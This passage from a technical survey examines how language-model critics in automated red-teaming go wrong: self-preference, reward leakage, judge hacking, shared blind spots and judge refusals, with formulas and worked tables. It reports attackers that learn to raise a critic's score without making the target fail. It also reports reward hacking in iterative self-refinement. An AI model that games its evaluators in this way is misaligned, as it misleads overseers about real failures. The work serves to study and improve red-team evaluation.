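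A third possibility is that the judge recognises its own work. Pombal's team asked nine open models to guess which outputs were theirs. On programming, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it failed to recognise. The difference is large, but the causation could run the other way, because a judge may be more likely to identify a program as its own if it rates the program highly.

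In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to eliminate the effect of style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. No model wrote anything, so no judge could respond to its own phrasing. Seven of the ten scored their own choices higher on average. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

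Judges gave a selection 0.43 points more when told it was "your own" than when told it came from "another language model". Who had actually chosen it made no measurable difference. In the same experiment on research proposals, the "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

Chae and colleagues take the disappearance of the effect in the unlabelled test as evidence against familiarity. That result is too weak to support the conclusion, because a selection of other people's sentences shows far fewer signs of the model that chose them than a paragraph in the model's own words. The labels are better evidence because they changed the scores of identical material, which familiarity cannot do.

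Model names seem to have much less influence than the words "your own". When Ansari's team revealed which model had written each medical answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) reports a similar test on cyber-defence plans. Four judges scored the same plans, sometimes with the judge's own model name attached, and the average shift in score across 108 comparisons was zero.

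### What reduces it

Hiding the author's name is easy but helps little, since most of the bias in the medical rankings was present even when the judges saw no names. Rubrics also help little. Ansari's judges showed a bias of 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one, and Pombal's judges showed self-preference even on criteria that a program could check.

Chen and Wang's team got a better result by having another model rewrite both answers in each comparison in one common style, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score from 18.7 points to 7.2. This remedy is awkward for red-teaming because an attack's success may depend on its wording, so a critic that reads a paraphrase is scoring a different attack.

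Panels of judges also help. A majority vote of five models from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4, though it made no difference for Qwen's largest model, which had shown no self-preference. Asking the judge to reason before it votes is unreliable. Roytburg's team found that this increased self-preference in some Qwen models, and in Pombal's tests, more reasoning effort brought no improvement for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) proposes changing the judge's activations while it reads, but this requires access to the model's weights, which is unavailable for most commercial critics.

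### From answers to attacks

A node critic usually scores one attempt at a time, but much of the evidence above comes from judges that saw rival texts side by side. Pombal's team compared the formats on IFEval and found far more self-preference in pairwise choices than in single scores or rubrics. The large figures from pairwise tests and rankings are therefore probably too high for a critic like TAP's. A closer guide is the score column in Ansari's results, which averages +0.17 on a scale of 0 to 5 and varies in sign, although even those judges saw all eight answers together. Chae's judges scored one item at a time, and their average was close to zero, with wide differences between judges.

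When one attacker writes every message in a search, self-preference can change the ranking only if it is stronger for some messages than for others. None of these studies set out to measure this variation, but two side results suggest that it exists. Self-preference rose or fell with the length of a model's own answers, and it was much stronger for programs that the judge recognised. A small average self-preference therefore gives only limited assurance that the ranking is unaffected.

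The risk of self-preference also depends on whose text the critic scores. When the critic scores the attacker's message, as in the topic check, using one model for both roles resembles the setup in these experiments. When it scores the target's reply, self-preference can arise only if the critic is the same model as the target or a similar one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, and in Pombal's tests GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to pass a failed program from the related model GPT-oss-120B as one from an unrelated model.

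The error may go in the opposite direction for replies. In ordinary evaluation a high score means good work, but in red-teaming it means that the target misbehaved. A critic that overrates the shop bot's reply would tend to miss an improper promise in it and score the attack too low. As a rough parallel, some criteria in Pombal's medical rubrics describe a fault and cost the answer points, and judges were especially prone to overrate their own answers on those criteria.

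A critic that continues the attacker's conversation sees the attack message as its own earlier turn, which is close to being told that the message is "your own". Running the critic in a fresh session with the same weights would easily avoid that cue, but nobody seems to have tested whether this changes the scores.

When a small model is both attacker and critic, overrating its own text may matter less than being a poor judge. The half-billion-parameter Qwen looked biased because it couldn't judge, and GPT-3.5 Turbo ruined TAP's search when it was the critic, even though it had written none of the attacks.

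No published study appears to have measured self-preference on attack prompts, though three come close. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models play criminals in a simulated world and used four models to judge how feasible each action was. Only Doubao-1.6 did both jobs, and it judged moves in the simulation, not prompts written to make another model fail. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) flags every round in which the judge is the same model as the target, but the attacker is always a separate model, and the judges never see its messages. Dingeto and Leeney used one model as attacker and judge, but their second judge re-scored verdicts on what the target had done, not on how promising the attacks were. A direct test would need two models that each write attacks and then score both sets.

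## How the scoring criteria leak into the attacks

Even a critic with no preference for the attacker's text can give misleading scores once the attacker has learned what scores well. **Reward leakage** means that information about the scoring reaches the attacker, so that scores rise without the target failing more often. The term has no settled meaning. Some researchers write about preference leakage, in-context reward hacking or overfitting to the judge, which are slightly different problems, and others call all of it reward hacking. Here, leakage refers to how the information reaches the attacker. One way the attacker can use that information is **judge hacking**, which means gaining score from a judge's errors instead of from real failures of the target.

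An attacker needs some information about its scores to improve. In the shop example, the critic's explanations might show that the bot offered to pass the request to a colleague, which could point the attacker to a real weakness. They might also reveal that the critic counts any sympathetic reply as progress. The attacker could then raise its scores by getting sympathetic replies from a bot that never promises anything.

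A held-out judge can help tell these cases apart. Suppose the testers run the same 50 goals twice, and the second time they show the attacker the critic's reasons as well as its scores.

| Successes recorded by | Scores only | Scores and reasons | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Held-out judge | 9 | 13 | 4 |

The reasons added 15 successes by the critic's count but only 4 by the held-out judge's. Most of the difference is probably leakage, unless the held-out judge missed real failures. If both counts had risen by about 15, the reasons would have been good advice for the attacker.

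### Through the attacker's context

The simplest way for the scoring criteria to reach the attacker is through its prompt, which includes the critic's scores in TAP and may include the critic's reasons or whole rubric in other systems.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes leaks found over months of running loops in which one language model rewrites an agent's instructions and another judges the agent's work. The agents reviewed contracts and source code, so this was not red-teaming, but the rewriting model had the attacker's job of raising a critic's score. In some early runs, the agents could open old result files that contained the expected answers. On one set of 47 contract cases, they found the answers and scored 100%, compared with 68.1% without the files.

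The judge's vocabulary leaked less visibly. One judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain technical terms. The rewriting model changed the instructions so that every explanation used such terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but according to Wahi, the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The record of earlier edits had not pointed to those terms, so the search seems to have found them through repeated scoring alone.

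The size of this jump is uncertain. Wahi ran each test once, with models from a single family. Both percentages could come from the same set of cases only if it had at least 65, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20, so the two rates may describe different cases.

Wahi also withheld some cases from the rewriting model, a common precaution that can expose memorised answers but not this kind of leak. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 withheld ones. Even with thousands of withheld cases, the same judge would have scored both groups, so instructions fitted to its vocabulary would have raised both rates. Detecting this leak requires scoring the results with a different judge.

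An older experiment separates the effect of a shared model from that of a shared conversation. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one instance of a model revise 23 college application essays five times each, while another instance scored each version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. They ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4. Three human annotators scored each version by the same rubric. A third instance of the model also scored the essays, but it saw only one essay at a time and didn't influence the revisions.

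| Who scored the essay | Saw earlier drafts and comments | Scores for the revised essays (GPT-3.5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in the loop | Yes | Well above the human scores |
| Same model outside the loop | No | Close to the human scores |
| Human annotators | No | Fell at the last revision |

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge were susceptible to the same shortcuts because they were the same model. The middle row of the table counts against this explanation, since that judge had the same weights but not the conversation, and it did not inflate its scores. A judge that can see its own advice may give an essay credit for following it, whether or not the essay has improved.

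The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds of the conversation. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Information reaching the author does not easily explain this pattern, because an author that sees three rounds of comments knows more about the judge than an author that sees one. The pattern fits better with the paper's other explanation, that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. But each setting had only 23 essays, so the study could easily have missed a real gap.

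In red-teaming, the closest parallel to the essay experiments is an attacker that also acts as critic in one continuous session, like Petri's auditor. The essay results suggest that a critic in a fresh session would be safer, even with the same weights. They are weak evidence about current models, since GPT-4 already showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5. Pan and colleagues also never used different models for the two roles.

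Feedback in the prompt can also make an attacker better. Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it sent attacks to the target one after another and read the results than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The tasks had rules that a program could check, such as never revealing a PIN, so the gain did not depend on a judge model.

Most searches both improve the attacks and fit them to the judge. In Wahi's loop, a judge can reject a proposed edit up to three times, and the rewriting model keeps the earlier objections in its conversation. An edit that passes on the third attempt may be better than the first two, or just better fitted to that judge.

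### Through shared weights

When one model is both attacker and critic, the attacker may be able to predict the critic's scores without reading the criteria. The tendencies that make a draft seem promising to the model as attacker may also make it score the draft highly as critic. This can happen even if the two roles run in separate sessions and share only the attacks.

There is little direct evidence that the scoring criteria leak into the attacks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the wording of the rubric, without showing them the answers under evaluation. The classifiers did meaningfully better than guessing, so someone who knows the rubric can partly anticipate the verdicts. That alone would not help an attacker much, because knowing that a judge passes nearly everything on one criterion, for example,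 doesn't tell the attacker what to write. It is more worrying for a search that the judges often failed to change their verdict when Bagaria and colleagues reversed either the answer or the criterion. A critic like that may fail to distinguish between two attempts.

Better measurements exist for models that are related but not identical. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge scores a model trained on the judge's own writing. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 to answer 30,000 prompts each, and trained a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. **Preference leakage** is the extra credit a judge gives a student because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data.

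Their score compares two students and their two related judges. For each student, they calculate

(win rate from its related judge − average win rate from both judges) ÷ average win rate from both judges

and then average the two results. If the students are equally good and each judge prefers its own student 60% of the time, both results are (60 − 50)/50, so the score is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, pairing GPT-4o with Gemini scored 23.6%, but pairing GPT-4o with Llama scored −0.1%. Preference leakage therefore doesn't always occur, even when the judge wrote the training data. Li and colleagues used the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing to test looser relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the data.

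| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts used again | 19.3% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The low figure in the last row doesn't show that an older related model makes a fair judge. The judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were weaker models and may have been less sensitive to any difference between the students.

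When asked which texts came from their own students, the judges did no better than guessing, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Hiding the author's name would not prevent this kind of bias.

The score depended heavily on how the student learned. Training directly on the answers gave the score of 23.6%, training on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers gave 5.2%, and putting four sample answers in the prompt gave −2.7%. The last result doesn't contradict the essay experiment, because the sample answers came without scores or comments.

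In red-teaming, an attacker has this kind of relationship with the critic if it began as a copy of the critic or learned from text the critic wrote. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker, for example, began as a copy of their standard critic. But Li and colleagues measured a preference for the student's own text, so their result, like those on self-preference, applies most directly when the critic scores the attacker's message.

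### Through training on the scores

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. An attacker trained this way can learn what a critic scores highly without seeing the critic's criteria or reasons, and what it learned stays in its weights after the search ends.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI warned that an attacker may appear successful because it found weaknesses in the grader, since automated graders often both reward the attacker and evaluate it. One of their attackers learned only from the scores of OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags harmful text in general. The classifier rated 96% of its attacks successful, but the success rate was 0% under a second grader that checked whether the target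 had done the specific thing named in the goal.

The graders used different criteria, so this result is weaker evidence of leakage than it seems. If the target produced harmful text on some other subject, the classifier flagged it correctly. The result shows that the attacker ignored its goals, but it doesn't show whether the attacker exploited any grading mistakes. A held-out judge is a fair test of leakage only if it uses the same definition of success as the critic.

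Adding the goal-specific grader to the reward helped only a little. Beutel and colleagues averaged its score with the classifier's, so the attacker could still earn half of the success reward by satisfying the classifier alone. The share of attacks that met their specific goal rose to 15% in one version and 3% in the versions trained to produce a series of varied attacks.

### One wrong reward among twelve

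*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* examines such errors during training. Researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained an attacker against guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, in a financial-services application. The attacker was a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b modified to refuse less. The main judge was a different model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so its mistakes can't have come from a model scoring its own attacks.

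In each of 50 rounds, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. The judge gives every reply a compliance score c from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the target fully followed its policy, and anything below 0.25 counts as a break. The attacker's reward is r = 1 − c. Training then uses the **group-relative advantage**, which compares each attack with the others written for the same goal:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + 0.1),

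where μ is the average reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Attacks with a positive A become more likely, and attacks with a negative A less likely.

As in a tree search, an equal bonus for all 12 attacks cancels out, but a mistake about one attack does not. Suppose all 12 attacks fail, and the judge correctly gives 11 of them a reward of 0.1 but mistakes the last for a success and gives it 0.9. That attack gets an advantage of about +2.3, while the others get about −0.2 each. If five of the others had really succeeded and also earned 0.9, its advantage would have been only +0.8. Wrong rewards therefore have the most influence on goals where the target is hardest to break, because few other attacks earn a high reward.

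The graded score gives the attacker something to learn from even when no attack crosses the 0.25 threshold. But an attacker's fast learning is poor evidence that the grades are accurate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that finer ratings often improved training without consistently improving the judge's accuracy.

Some wrong rewards in the bank's loop could come from attacks that omit required content. In one task, the attacker must include a specified piece of personal information, such as a phone number, in a text that a detector scans. If the attacker leaves the number out, the detector finds nothing and seems to have failed. The training loop guards against this by searching the attack for the exact value and giving no credit for evading the detector if the value is missing. However, an exact search can also reject an attack that contains the value in an unusual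 format.

The researchers used 800 cases drawn from the attacker's texts to compare other ways to check for the value. One was Jev, a commercial model built to make decisions rather than write text.

| Check | Accepts when the value is absent | Rejects when the value is present |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model check | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Transcription followed by matching | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
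| Jev | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The first kind of error gives credit to an attack that tested nothing, and the second rejects a valid attack. Opus and Jev are too close to rank on these figures, but both are clearly better than the other two.

The other problem is **wrong-goal credit**. Suppose the shop's bot refuses the discount but reveals another customer's address. This is a serious failure that the testers should record, but the attack has not achieved its goal. If the judge rewards it anyway, the attacker is trained towards something other than the goal. The bank's scorer is designed to prevent this by checking the goal's success criterion and vetoing any break it attributes to an unrelated fault, but the veto works only if the judge correctly interprets what happened.

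The researchers picked 274 breaks recorded by Opus whose written reasons suggested a mismatch with the goal. One author read the replies and found that none of the attacks had achieved its goal. Jev rejected 223 of them, or 81%. Some of these rejections reflect Jev's general strictness, because it also rejected about a third of all the breaks that Opus recorded in the wider collection. But 81% is far above that rate, so Jev seems to detect many of these mistakes. The 274 cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common wrong-goal credit is.

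The results for a third model, Laya, show the limits of using agreement to measure quality. After training on Opus's verdicts, Laya agreed with Opus on 92% of new cases, up from 53%. But a model trained to copy a judge will probably copy some of the judge's mistakes too, and the researchers didn't test Laya on the 274 cases. Laya would therefore be a doubtful choice as a held-out judge for an attacker that had learned from Opus.

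In all these comparisons, the researchers re-scored stored examples. They did not replace the judge during training, so their results don't show whether Jev's verdicts would have produced a better attacker. They also caution that a judge's mistake doesn't prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. But the loop could make such mistakes more serious, because it introduces vaguer goals as the attacker collects wins, and the researchers note that a wrongly credited goal may come up again.

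### Who supplies the reward elsewhere

GPT-Red is rewarded based on several checks. Programs decide whether a direct prompt injection, which tries to override the developer's instructions in the chat, broke a stated rule. For attempts to obtain forbidden content, a rubric measures how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. Programs and language models also check whether the attack was legitimate, and an invalid attack earns zero. One filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material, since the target would add nothing. If the judge models that comment on the attacker's drafts also contribute to the reward, their preferences can influence the attacker through both its context and its training.

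Judge hacking also happens when the judge is a program. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases, where the checking code recorded a violation even though the target had arguably done nothing wrong.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a target and an evaluator in turn, all starting as separate copies of one Qwen3 model. The attacker's main reward comes from the evaluator's verdict on the target's reply. Another language model adds a reward if the attack keeps the meaning of the original request, and a penalty discourages repetition. The evaluator learns from labels decided by a majority vote of several other models, which gives it a source of correction outside the loop.

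The quality of that reward depends heavily on the model's size. On the team's own test of sorting replies into unsafe, refusing and helpful, the evaluator with 14 billion parameters was right 98% of the time after training. The versions with 8 and 4 billion parameters reached only 64% and 56%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a closed loop may amplify the evaluator's errors from one round to the next.

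However, they measured the attacker's final success with GPT-5.2 instead of the evaluator. By GPT-5.2's count, the largest attacker's ASR against Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68% over 16 rounds of training. The attacker therefore seems to have become better at attacking by learning from its related evaluator. To tell whether it also learned to exploit that evaluator's scoring, we would need the evaluator's own success counts for the same attacks.

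## Mistakes and refusals that attacker and critic share

A critic that has the same gap in knowledge as the attacker can mislead a search, even if it doesn't favour the attacker's text and the attacker has learned nothing about the scoring. Suppose the shop's rule counts store credit as a discount, but the model in both roles doesn't. It will rarely write a message that leads the bot to offer credit, and it will give a low score to a reply that offers credit worth 30% of the order. The bot has broken the rule, but the search drops the node and may report that the bot resisted.

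The critic would have given that reply the same score if another model had written the customer's message, so this isn't self-preference. Hiding the author's name wouldn't help. Roytburg's team designed their control to subtract this kind of mistake and isolate favouritism, but these mistakes still harm a search.

Safety training can create a similar overlap. A model that has learned to avoid harmful material may refuse to write an attack, or write a weak one. As critic, it may refuse to score a harmful reply, or score it too low.

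### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two scorers are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 10% of that 10%, or 1% of all cases. If their mistakes tend to fall on the same cases, the formula is

share of cases where both are wrong = p² + r·p(1 − p),

where p is each scorer's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are independent, 1 if the scorers always err together). With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

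| Out of 1,000 cases | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 | 900 |
| Only one right | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| Share of the first scorer's mistakes that the second gets right | 90% | 45% | 0% |
| How often the two agree | 82% | 91% | 100% |

The two scorers agree more often as the second becomes less useful, so a tester who took agreement as a sign of quality would choose the worse pair.

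Shared gaps can do less harm than separate ones. Suppose a target has 1,000 weaknesses, of which the attacker would never try 100 and the critic would undervalue 100. If the critic only chooses among the attacker's drafts, the search misses a weakness when either role fails. It misses 190 weaknesses if the gaps are independent and 145 if the correlation between them is 0.5, because the critic then rejects fewer of the attacker's good drafts.

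The comparison reverses if the critic also suggests new directions and a final judge checks every attempt. The search then misses a weakness only when the attacker and critic both miss it, which happens 10 times with independent gaps and 55 times at r = 0.5. Sharing a model therefore does the most harm in systems that rely on the critic for ideas.

### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes by taking the questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong option. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. Some excess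 is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using a critic from a different company than the attacker therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

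Kim's team then used the best model from each company as a judge, treating its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, since it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Writing style did not affect this test, so the bias came entirely from the judge's own errors.

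Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges that read full answers also favour similar models. Their similarity measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. If two models each get half of the four-option questions right, by chance they would both be right 25% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 8% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 33%. If they agree on 60% of the questions, κ is 0.4. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option, not just its final choice.

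Nine open models judged written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%. Across the nine judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Much of this reflected accuracy, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers adjusted for it. They caution that a correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

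In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models check solutions written by themselves and by other models, much as a critic checks an attacker's work. The paper reports that they were too ready to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from their own family. When the two models came from different families, the checker accepted more wrong solutions the more alike they were. A critic with the same tendency would keep attacks that won't work, and the search would waste messages on them.

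### Current models and panels

Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes overlap heavily. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges, they were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The formula above implies that two judges with that correlation and an error rate of 8% would both be wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a dataset built for safety training, the three judges were right only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60.

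A common way to express the loss is to calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

equivalent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a huge panel is worth only two independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to models that decided whether one sentence follows from another, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to models that checked product labels for online shops.

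| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, general pairs | 3 leading models from 3 companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety pairs | The same 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, general pairs | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

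When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

Some of these shared errors may actually be errors in the human labels. If three good judges all disagree with a wrong label, the calculation counts all three as making the same mistake. For judges that err on only 8% of pairs, a few bad labels in every hundred could account for much of the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed their estimate for the ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that bad labels would matter less.

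The evidence on whether using models from different suppliers reduces shared mistakes is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Hossain's general test, the correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one, it was only 0.07. But the small models also made many more mistakes, so a panel of six leading and five small models reached the right majority verdict less often than a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok, 91.5% against 93.3%.

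These figures compare judges doing the same job. Nobody seems to have measured how often an attacker fails to propose the same things that its critic undervalues, so we can't give a value for r when one model fills both roles.

A single critic's mistakes are also likely to be correlated. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on attacks over long conversations, warns that a judge that misreads one conversation may misread others with a similar structure. In a search tree, sibling nodes share most of their text, so one misreading could affect a whole branch.

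### Three judges in ADVERSA

An attacker can refuse often enough to ruin a test. In preliminary trials for ADVERSA, Owiredu-Ashley found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so the project trained a version of Llama-3.1-70B to refuse less. But a model that refuses as attacker may still work well as critic. Kang and colleagues found that the target explained failed attacks better than a separate session did, but often refused to write the next attack or wrote a weaker one.

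ADVERSA's pilot study used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as both targets and judges. The attacker had one conversation of up to ten rounds with each target on each of five goals. All three judges scored every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A median of 4 or more counted as a success and ended the conversation. The attacker never saw the scores, so the judges could end a conversation but not otherwise steer it.

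Four of the 15 conversations succeeded, three of them in the first round, and all three judges scored each success at 4 or 5. A shorter version of Owiredu-Ashley's paper gives the rates at which pairs of judges chose exactly the same score across 112 replies:

- Claude and GPT-5.2: 60%
- Gemini and GPT-5.2: 52%
- Claude and Gemini: 41%

Most disagreements were about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which can't change the success rate. These disagreements could still matter a lot for a critic that ranks unfinished attempts, because nearly all the replies it ranks will be refusals of some kind. The study also has no human scores, so it can't show whether the judges were right when they agreed.

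Judges gave their own replies an average score of 1.87 and the other models' replies 1.76, where a higher score means more misbehaviour. If anything, they were slightly harsher on themselves, but Owiredu-Ashley considers the sample too small to establish a difference. According to the longer version of the paper, the judges read only the latest reply, but according to the shorter version, they read the whole conversation.

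In early runs of 30 rounds, the attacker began to lose track of its goal after about 15 rounds and copied the target's polite tone. By rounds 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this **attacker drift**. If the same model had also been the critic in that conversation, its scores might have drifted as well. The main study limited conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker to stay on its goal.

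The attacker refused to write a message in 3 of its 41 rounds against Gemini and never refused against the other two targets. According to the paper, such refusals make a target look more resistant than it is, but these were probably too few to have much effect. The small sample is a bigger problem. The study ran one conversation for each goal and target, so the overall success rate of 27% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 52%, and the results can't support a ranking of the three targets.

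### Refusing to score and scoring too low

A critic that scores a node too low gives wrong information about it, but a critic that refuses gives none. If the log records a refusal as the lowest score, the two cases can't be distinguished, and the search will delete the node as if the target had resisted.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports that the judge refused to score two of the six safety questions in a Portuguese test, whatever the tested model had answered. The judge's interface returned each refusal as a normal response, not an error, so the questions dropped out of the average unnoticed, and the team had to correct eight earlier reports. Because the questions triggered these refusals, they affected every tested model equally. A critic that refuses only when a reply is harmful would do more damage to a search, since it would leave the most successful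 nodes without a score.

A refusal is also different from a verdict that the program can't read. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges and recorded the two separately, because each reveals something different about a judge.

The opposite mix-up occurred in *RefusalBench* (2026), where one judge applied the label "non-responsive", meant for failures to answer, to 58% of the replies it read. Many of those replies contained long technical answers that the judge had mislabelled. Two other judges used the label for 17% and 10% of the same replies.

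A log can keep these events apart with a separate code for each:

| What happened | What to log | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The critic refuses to score | No score; "critic refused"; the goal and node | Send the node to another critic |
| The critic's output is unreadable | No score; "unreadable" | Ask again, then leave the score missing |
| The critic gives a low score | The score and the critic's reason | Use the score, but have another judge re-score a sample of low-scoring nodes |
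| The attacker refuses to write | "No attack sent" | Don't count the round as resistance by the target |

Refusals are easy to count, but scores that are too low can't be counted the same way because they look like correct low scores. Only a second judge or a human reader can find them, and a second judge with the same blind spot will also score those outputs too low.

If the final judge refuses to rule on some goals, the missing verdicts also affect the reported ASR. Suppose attacks succeed on 20 of 50 goals, but the judge refuses to rule on 10 goals, including 6 of the successes, so only 14 successes are recorded. Leaving out the 10 goals gives an ASR of 35%, and counting them as failures gives 28%, while the true figure is 40%. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety study, leaves missing verdicts as missing. Testers who do this can also report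 the range of possible ASRs, which here runs from 28% if all 10 unjudged attacks failed to 48% if all 10 succeeded.

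## When the critic also decides the reported success rate

When the critic is also the final judge, attacks it wrongly marks as successful count toward the reported attack success rate. How much this distorts the rate depends on the judge's error rates and on how many attempts it scores during the search.

### One verdict per goal

Suppose first that the attacker sends one attack for each goal, and the judge gives one verdict on each reply. Let a be the judge's false positive rate and b its false negative rate. The judge records a share 1 − b of the real successes and wrongly adds a share a of the failures, so

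observed ASR = (1 − b) × true ASR + a × (1 − true ASR).

Solving for the true ASR gives

true ASR = (observed ASR − a) / (1 − a − b).

*ATTCK-R* compared its judge with human labels on 279 cases. The judge and the humans agreed that there was a violation in 104 cases and no violation in 142. The judge missed 18 violations that the humans found and reported 15 where they found none. Its false positive rate was 15 out of 157, or 9.6%, and its false negative rate was 18 out of 122, or 14.8%. A judge with those error rates would report the following.

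| True ASR | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ASR | 9.6% | 13.3% | 24.7% | 39.8% | 70.1% |
| Share of recorded successes that are real | 0% | 32% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

The judge overstates the attack success rate (ASR) for robust targets and understates it for weak ones. Its false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true ASR of about 39%.

ATTCK-R applies the formula to its own average ASR of 70.6%, after rounding the error rates up to 12% and 15%. It reports a true rate of about 70%, but those numbers give (70.6 − 12)/73, or 80%. The paper's range of 68% to 73% is doubtful for the same reason. The 80% isn't a reliable estimate either, because the error rates cover violations of any severity, while the ASR counts only severe ones.

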